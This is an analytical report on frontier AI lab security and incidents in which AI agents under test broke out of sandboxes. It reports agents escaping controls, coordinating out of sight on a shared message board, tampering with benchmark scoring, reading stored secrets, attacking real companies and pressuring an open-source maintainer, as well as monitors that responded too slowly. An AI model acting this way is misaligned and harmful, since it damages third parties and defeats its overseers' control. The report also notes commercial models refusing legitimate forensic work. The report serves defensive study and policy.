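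Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the report at the Washington Post's request. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem, 凤凰网 reports. In his view, companies everywhere struggle with the risks of outside software, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

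Anthropic's monitoring partly worked. The company said it had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and shut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). That may be fast enough to stop an intruder who still has several barriers to cross, but it was too slow to keep the agents from reaching staff messages, and a thief could have kept copies of them.

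### Placing both efforts on RAND's scale

| | Hacktron | Cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| Target | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| People | Three | Unknown (the company has four founders) |
| Time | Under 72 hours from initial discovery to repository | Under 12 hours, after days of failed attempts by Anthropic's account |
| Cost | Under $3,000 for AI, plus labor | Unknown |
| Reached | Employee accounts and a private code repository | Sales, HR and IT systems, including staff messages |
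| Not reached or not read | Source code (not read) | Customer conversations, source code and weights, by Anthropic's account |

Hacktron's effort fits OC2 fairly well because it probably cost less than that level's $10,000 budget. If all three researchers worked for three days, their nine days of labor would cost about $3,600 at $100,000 a year, the pay implied by RAND's OC4 budget. Adding $3,000 for AI brings the total to $6,600, almost exactly what OpenAI paid them. The estimate excludes any preparation before the initial discovery and the years the researchers spent learning their trade.

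Cathedral is harder to place, and the public facts seem to support only a range from OC2 to OC3. Its investors have put in $160 million, far more than the $10 million an OC4 attacker can spend on one operation, but the company probably spent only a tiny fraction of that on Anthropic. The time it took would fit OC2 or even OC1. However, its agents may have been expensive to develop, and an amateur could not have bought them off the shelf.

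Neither result shows that the company as a whole falls below SL2. A system at SL2 only *probably* stops an OC2 operation, so an occasional success is consistent with the rating. The two results may also be unrepresentative, because researchers who break into a famous company have good reason to announce it, while those who fail usually say nothing. If a hundred teams tried and two succeeded, the companies' defenses would look much better than these two stories suggest. But spies who succeed keep quiet too, so public reports also leave out some successful attacks.

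### What stronger attackers could do

Tangermann quotes an unnamed US official who said, in response to Cathedral's report, that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind. This reasoning is sound for business systems. An OC3 attacker with $1 million could pay for about 150 efforts the size of Hacktron's and needs only one to work. The attacker might also have a model that, like Anthropic's Mythos models, is better than Opus 5 at exploiting flaws.

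The companies have closed these routes, but a stronger attacker could look for others like them. Anthropic has no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral used the flaws. This is only slightly reassuring, because RAND warns that the most advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years.

Laboratories can protect model weights differently from everyday business software, so the same reasoning does not extend to the weights. Hundreds of employees need the sales software and the messaging system every day, and many of those tools have to connect to other companies' services. A laboratory can keep the weights on a few servers, give very few people access and limit how much data can leave. Neither team is known to have tested those barriers, so neither the teams' success nor the fact that the weights stayed safe is evidence of how strong the barriers are.

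Access to business systems would still help someone who wanted the weights. Staff messages and meeting transcripts can reveal who can access the weights and make those people easier to deceive. Both operations might therefore count as successes in RAND's 2024 ratings, which gave credit for partial progress. Separating the weights from business systems also does much less to protect algorithmic insights, because employees discuss them in messages and documents stored on those systems.

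Outside evaluators have also stress-tested laboratories' internal monitoring, which matters most for AI systems that already have access.

### Testing for attackers stronger than the team

No company can hire a team as capable as an OC5 attacker, but a company can give an ordinary team some of the advantages such an attacker would have. For example, it could show the team the full network design, or let the team start inside the business systems that Cathedral reached and try to get from there to a marked file stored beside the weights.

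Organizers of military exercises sometimes declare that a defense has failed. A laboratory could do the same with one layer of its security to find out whether the remaining layers would stop an attacker who had a zero-day for that layer, without anyone having to discover the zero-day. It could also declare several layers lost to account for a technique that defeats them all at once.

The four layers that RAND recommends for SL4 make six possible pairs, so six exercises would cover the loss of any two layers. If the team got to the file in any exercise, the laboratory would know which two layers it must not lose together. If the team failed in all six, Herley's objection would still apply to the remaining layers, but the laboratory would have tested a security margin without having to forecast how attackers might get through the other two.

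## Incidents in which AI systems exceeded their assumed limits

Since 2025, AI systems have broken into organizations that never agreed to a test. In most of the public cases, no human attacker was involved. A developer or evaluator was measuring how well a model could hack, and the model went beyond the test. The testers had made assumptions about what the model could reach and what it would try.

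### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of nearly 900 software flaws. Each AI agent worked on a task in its own sandbox, without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using the models to hack, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

The agents needed ordinary software for their work, so OpenAI let them fetch it through an internal service that kept copies of public packages. OpenAI later explained in a technical report that its controls had balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The designers assumed that agents could get packages from the service but not use it to reach the internet. They also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately, although they could all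 write to the same service.

Both assumptions failed. Agents used the service as a shared message board. From July 8, they used a zero-day in the service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into its systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded some internal data and four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

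About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives these figures in its summary of a review by METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The agents most often joined to learn how ExploitGym scored answers so they could trick or tamper with the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity, and the research model for most of the rest.

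Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Over five days, that averages one action every 25 seconds. A human team that failed so often might give up or run out of time, but these agents could replace a failed approach almost immediately.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's review of the attack, said that the agent requested only a simulation whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems. The agent's behavior therefore limited the damage, so the outcome is weak evidence that Hugging Face's defenses would have stopped an attacker who wanted to destroy data.

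### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's account shows that the agents' behavior had been developing for two months.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left the first message asking other agents for help | None reported |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
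| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, which had crashed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw it had found, and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw | None reported until July 19 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |
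| July 20 | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and disclosed the incident the next day |

Different people at OpenAI saw different parts of this. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize in early July that the message board existed or how significant it was. The signs may have been harder to interpret because responders expect to see hacking during a hacking test.

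The July 5 repair kept the agents off the internet for only about a day after testing resumed. Böhme and Moore's strategy of fixing each weak link after an attack works badly against agents that find the next one that quickly.

The events of July 19 are more worrying for a laboratory that wants to protect its own assets. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for security tools, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's research infrastructure. One flaw they used was already public, but OpenAI had not yet fixed it on that machine. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind.

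OpenAI's alarm worked, but the response was too slow for attackers that operated continuously. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity and expects them to pause it if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

### Two companies, one attack

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a detection system in which a language model sorts security alerts to find the serious ones. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the attack but did not know which model was behind it. KQED reported that this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

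On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It still did not know that its own agents were the attackers. The two companies realized this on July 20, 12 days after the agents' July escape. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that two of them were already on Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials.

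Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack records with AI agents running on commercial models, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A laboratory that plans to use AI in its defense should therefore check beforehand that the model will not refuse the work.

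The attack spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

### OpenAI's explanation and California's lawsuit

OpenAI said the failure happened partly because blocking direct internet access did not stop agents from reaching other services that had access. It also said that the monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior had mostly covered employees' use of coding agents, not research tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied this attack, and a new one would be much harder to catch.

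The test also pushed agents toward cheating. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using off-limits tools and systems.

OpenAI concluded that defenders should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or must proceed one step at a time. It recommended several independent controls for each security goal, since any one of them may fail. RAND makes a similar case for layered defenses. Several layers can amount to only one if they all depend on the same service.

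On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices, and make it give up any profits from the risky practices.

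California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and said the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

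OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its timeline only partly supports this. Nobody could have been expected to predict the specific zero-day, but by July 5 OpenAI knew that agents in this test had taken control of the service that stood between them and the internet. Another attempt was therefore foreseeable, and designers can plan for a barrier to fail without knowing how it will fail.

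### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. In each, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge built by the security company Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

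Three different models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
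- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search had missed the relevant records. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

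The failed assumption was that the test network was sealed. It was open, so the models did not need a zero-day to get out, and in the three cases disclosed in July they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had moved staff to security work in the spring, but it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside companies. For most tests, it had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

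No victim is known to have noticed the activity. The two organizations Anthropic could reach at first had not detected it, although the earliest of the first three incidents found dated from April. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months. The delay came from not looking, since Anthropic found the first three cases within a day of starting its search.

In July, Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because Claude had seemed to believe it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers reran parts of Mythos 5's attack with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

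In a simulated version of that scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were still willing to about 30% of the time. Both newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to real situations.

Telling a model that it is isolated does not isolate it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. It also asks them to give the model rules, such as not to access the internet, instead of telling it that access is impossible. A rule works only if the model obeys it, so rules can supplement a network block but not replace it.

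### The UK institute's deliberate internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident that involved no mistake in network settings. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. In ten runs, agents used this access to take unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

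In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behavior began. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI acknowledged that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

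AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet only for legitimate parts of the task. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." Its threat model was still out of date when the unauthorized actions began, even though AISI's job is to measure AI progress and OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident had served as a public warning four days earlier.

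Agents took unauthorized actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, an error in the instructions made agents think they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed, so the error is only part of the explanation.

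The attempt to manipulate a maintainer also matters for estimates of what AI attackers can do, because most hacking tests measure only technical skill. RAND's experts gave even amateurs about a 50% chance of deceiving employees, and AISI's case shows that an agent may try such deception without anyone suggesting it.

### Outside attackers who use AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known case of people using AI to carry out cyberattacks. A group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and banned the accounts as it identified them.

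Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. If human labor was the main limit on the group, that would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

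The group relied mainly on widely available hacking tools, so AI gave it more labor and speed but no new methods. Anthropic had expected its safeguards to keep Claude from doing this kind of work, and they failed. Any target that judged attackers by their staff would also have underestimated this group. The 80% to 90% figure comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

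The attack on Hugging Face appears to be the most advanced AI-run intrusion disclosed since then. Its agents found and used previously unknown flaws without human direction. No outside group is publicly known to have used AI agents in the same way, but OpenAI considers deliberate attacks of this kind a credible near-term threat and expects them to be more sophisticated.

Tom's Hardware reported that a small group of unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. They guessed where Anthropic hosted it, using information from a breach at Mercor, which recruits people for AI feedback work. They reportedly used the model only for simple tasks, such as creating websites. Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a model should be safe even if its address is known.

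### The public record on stolen weights

No frontier laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights. The people who used Mythos without permission could send it requests, but they are not known to have copied the model. Anthropic could therefore end their access, which it could not do if they had a copy. In August, Anthropic described the theft of weights as a risk and did not report any case.

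The closest known events are leaks of weights that a company had already shared. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. In 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older model. Neither leak required anyone to break into a laboratory, because both companies had given out copies and trusted the recipients to keep them private.

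The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because successful spies keep quiet. If, for example, each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 73% chance that three thefts all stayed secret.

The 2026 incidents are also inconclusive. They show that organizations can miss intrusions for months, but most of the victims were not guarding anything like model weights. Weights are also so large that copying them should be easier to notice than copying a few hundred rows of a database.

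### How much was superior ability

| Case | Failed assumption | Who noticed | Time to discovery | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents could not reach the internet through an internal service | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Days for Hugging Face, 12 days for OpenAI | Superior ability and missed warnings |
| Anthropic's tests | The test network was sealed | Anthropic, by searching old records | Up to about seven months | A configuration mistake |
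| AISI's test | Agents would use the internet only as intended | AISI's security team | Three days | An outdated judgment of risk |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Safeguards would stop large-scale misuse | Anthropic | Unknown | Familiar methods with much more labor |

Ordinary mistakes played a part in all the testing incidents. A verified network block would have prevented Anthropic's four cases, and a list of permitted sites might have prevented AISI's. These measures are cheap and well known. OpenAI did block direct access, but its agents got out anyway, so the same measures would not have been enough there.

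A mistake also does more harm when the AI system is more capable. A weak model with an open internet connection would probably have done no harm, because it could not have broken into anything. With Mythos 5, the same connection led to a break-in at a security company. Laboratories may therefore have many old errors that have been harmless so far but will become dangerous with the next model. They could look for these errors before testing a new model.

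Superior ability mattered most in the OpenAI case, where the agents found unknown flaws, which would have been hard to prevent. But they were also helped by shared credentials and a common place to exchange messages, and nobody stopped them for weeks. If OpenAI had kept ExploitGym switched off after July 5, its agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face that month.

### What the public accounts leave out

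Most of these accounts come from the organizations that ran the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each had reasons to appear open and competent, and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for their review, but their agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. They did not examine how well the safeguards worked or how far the agents got into either company's systems, nor did they verify OpenAI's report. METR has a broader agreement with Anthropic that includes access to employees, and AISI also plans an outside review.

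The number of disclosed incidents depends on how hard organizations look. Anthropic found its four cases because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and a company that never searched would have nothing to report. A laboratory with four known incidents may therefore be safer than one with none. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents at OpenAI is also hard to compare with Anthropic's four, because each total depends on how serious an event must be to count.

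The reports also don't give a rate that can be used as the probability that the next model will get out of a particular laboratory's sandbox. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten among 122, or about one in 12. AISI gave every agent internet access and used some of the most capable models available, whereas Anthropic's total includes older models and runs that may never have had an internet connection.

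The first account of an incident can also lead defenders to an incomplete remedy. A laboratory that read only Anthropic's July report might have sealed its test networks and considered the problem solved. The later investigation gave laboratories a reason to prepare also for a model that keeps attacking despite strong signs that its targets are real.

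## Which attackers published standards and company policies plan for

AISI's outdated assumption about its agents became public only because AISI reported the incident. Other assumptions are easier to find, because security standards, company policies and laws often state or imply which attackers a laboratory should be able to stop. The most demanding draft standard is written for attacks by the world's strongest intelligence services. Anthropic designs its current protections against criminals, activists and industrial spies.

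### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants frontier laboratories to be able to withstand the top operations of the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026, it published version 0.1 of its standard, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote as an overlay, a list of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security measures and rules, called controls. The overlay has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and supply chain security. A laboratory would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

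The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5. The standard is mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that by then a frontier model will be worth more for research inside the laboratory than for serving customers. States would have strong reasons to steal such a model or to stop a rival from having it. The laboratory could also isolate itself more, since it would depend less on connections to customers.

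RAND's studies dealt mainly with theft, but the SL5 standard also covers sabotage and loss of access. It applies to model weights, research code, and the models' inputs and outputs.

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave stays in a single facility and runs only code that has passed testing and has an approved digital signature. A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights inside even if every other measure fails.

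Under this limit, any larger transfer between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates on disks once a day, and they ask for better ideas.

This first version concentrates on measures that take years:

- **Buildings** follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle secret information, including shielding against stray radio signals.
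- **Chips** must protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access. Current commercial chips fall short, and their makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.
- **Staff** fall into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those who have more access.

The task force wants laboratories to be able to activate Security Level 5 (SL5) within six months of deciding to, which requires having the parts that take longest already in place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. In that case, the standard could come too late to protect the laboratories it was written for.

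### What the SL5 draft leaves open

A laboratory could follow every control in the draft and still fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against states. They also require laboratories to screen outside data for hidden attacks, but say the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They therefore call for isolating new data until it passes automated and human checks, and for investing in detection research.

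The draft counts a misaligned AI system as an insider threat but leaves measures specific to it for later versions. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the defenses against states already provide much of the protection needed against such a system. This argument is convincing for an AI system that tries to copy itself out, because it would face the same isolated network and limit on outgoing data as a spy.

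The argument is much weaker for sabotage. An AI system that does research has to write code and run experiments, and could falsify a result without sending anything out of the building. Staff vetting does not prevent this. The draft confines AI-run experiments to restricted environments outside the weight enclaves, which limits what a saboteur could reach. But AI systems would do most of the work in a laboratory that has almost automated its research, so controls on them are probably the most important thing missing from version 0.1.

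A description of the attacker by staff and budget may also become outdated quickly. A state whose AI agents did the work of 100,000 experts would have far more labor than OC5's 1,000 people, without hiring anyone. The bandwidth limit would still protect against that state, but the draft's software defenses might not.

The draft's acknowledgments thank contributors including Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. They state that being listed does not imply endorsing everything in the document, so the list does not commit Anthropic or OpenAI to building to SL5.

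### SL3 and the US government's work

RAND has been working on a standard for SL3, the level meant to defend against OC3 attackers such as well-known criminal groups. According to NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on July 22 and 23, RAND's Jair Aguirre presented this work in the same session as Thiergart's talk on SL5. Bennett Tomlinson of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing and standards center, presented a framework for a data center security standard.

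Four days after the workshop, NIST opened a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) for public comment. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It lists threats and possible solutions but does not specify an attacker that every data center must be able to stop.

Guo and Tomlinson say in their draft that autonomy makes AI agents "insiders" too. They also say that AI lowers the barrier for attackers, speeds up the development of zero-day attacks and makes fully autonomous attacks possible. They cite a sharp fall in the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack, but the figure they give, "more than 1,000 since 2018", has no unit, so it is hard to use for planning.

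The draft also notes that hardware in very large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that their complexity and speed make anomalies harder to spot. An alarm that treats every unexpected event as a possible intrusion would be of little use there.

Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment. A related project will cover the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling, supply chain and staff. Their draft nearly complements SL5 version 0.1, which starts with buildings, chips and people. A data center owner would need both, but they are based on different assumptions about the attacker.

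The comment period ended on September 25. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis on the law firm Wiley's website, says the final guidance may become part of procurement or contract requirements, as earlier NIST publications have. The voluntary guidance could then become compulsory for companies that sell to the government.

### Where older data center standards do not fit

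Until these projects are finished, laboratories have to rely on standards written for other purposes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews the most widely used ones, including NIST's general catalog, ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, which is a common basis for security audits. It considers attacks by highly capable states and sophisticated insiders on a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models.

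The review found the standards effective in the environments they were designed for, but some of their assumptions do not hold in AI training. One is that security staff can monitor traffic entering or leaving the data center and inspect it along the way. In a training cluster, most traffic flows in enormous volumes between chips inside the building, over networks with no suitable inspection points.

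The foundation also found that existing standards do not adequately cover who can access checkpoints or how to make sure nobody has altered them. A training run can last for months, so engineers regularly save the model's current state as a checkpoint in case the hardware fails. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. The foundation recommends protecting checkpoint storage as strictly as a laboratory's most privileged systems.

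The foundation gives the same priority to the management network, which staff use to control the machines and update their built-in software, because an intruder there could spread across a whole cluster. It also warns that responders may hesitate to contain an attack when stopping the machines wastes expensive computing time.

Like the SL5 Task Force, the foundation recommends adding an overlay to NIST's catalog instead of starting from scratch. It also wants common names for AI incidents, such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, so that organizations can prepare a response to each. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate is weak evidence that a company could stop a state from stealing its weights, though it may show that the company manages ordinary security well.

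### How Anthropic's promises changed

Companies set out their security commitments in policies on catastrophic risk. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

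Version 2.2 also narrowed the list of attackers covered by ASL-3, Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the reasons. The company's main concern at ASL-3 was that many people might get help with chemical or biological weapons from an unguarded model. It thought this more likely to happen through a trick that bypassed the safeguards than through theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. Its concern about automated AI research was mostly sabotage by the AI systems. These arguments are reasonable for the threats they address, but they don't cover a spy who wants the weights for hacking or for a rival's research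 and needs only one employee to steal one copy.

In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the unilateral promise. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world could become less safe. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is largest for AI that can automate research:

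| | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Research into unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers | Protection roughly in line with SL4, based on the strongest plausible attackers |
| Human insiders | Central logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | Controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive |
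| AI insiders | The same logs, and tests of the model's behavior | A strong case that AI systems are unlikely to cause catastrophe on their own |

These measures apply when AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or when AI contributions have doubled the pace of progress and seem likely to speed it up further. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and says it has been hard to make precise. A vague threshold is a problem for security measures that take a long time to build, because a laboratory that waits until it is sure AI has crossed the threshold will start late.

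Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no one else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will match those protections. It admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition holds.

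The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the policy's attention to insiders and its reference to SL4. Both improve the policy's description of adequate security, but they are weaker as promises because the SL4 target and the controls on the chief executive appear only among the industry recommendations.

### Whom Anthropic defends against now

The current policy also requires a public risk report every three to six months, which gives outsiders more information about the company's threat model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats sabotage by the company's own models as a separate threat. It assesses eight ways a model could do this, such as copying itself out of the company's systems, poisoning its successors' training data or leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

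By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" because of recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company uses Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model heavily for coding and other internal work, so the AI insiders in its threat model already exist.

Anthropic had also concluded in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its security plans now cover escapes by its own models and break-ins by attackers using its models or others. It configured its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights. One reason was that Mythos had become a target for "well-resourced attackers".

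Anthropic still does not claim it can stop the strongest of those attackers. According to a security blogger's summary of the August report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the weight protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those two groups.

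Anthropic tells readers that it expects attackers it cannot yet stop, which is much more useful than a general promise of strong security. Congress's auditors, by contrast, could not tell whether nuclear regulators had assumed a weaker attacker because the threat was small or because the defenses were expensive. The report also gives reasons to expect the gap between attackers and defenses to grow, including new data centers with uneven security and models that improve faster than the security protecting them. Tighter controls on legitimate access also make theft more attractive.

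### Other companies' policies

Other large developers have defined their security goals in different ways. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy used RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models that could help considerably with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. xAI's August 2025 policy aimed to stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state. Meta's 2025 policy named no attacker and called for protecting its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

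OpenAI's April 2025 policy set two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. OpenAI could also relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. These details date from 2025, and companies revise such policies often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

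In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

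The scores cover all of risk management, so they are not a ranking of the companies' security, but several findings are relevant to capability uncertainty. Most companies scored near zero on finding risks they had not already listed, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Measures against losing control of AI systems were mostly research directions. Some companies had weakened commitments without explaining why, and several judged their own risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry over time.

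Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, not their practices, and some of the scoring was subjective. Their study also predates Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy, so the 34% applies to the earlier version.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Under the code, each signatory states which attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders, and the company must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

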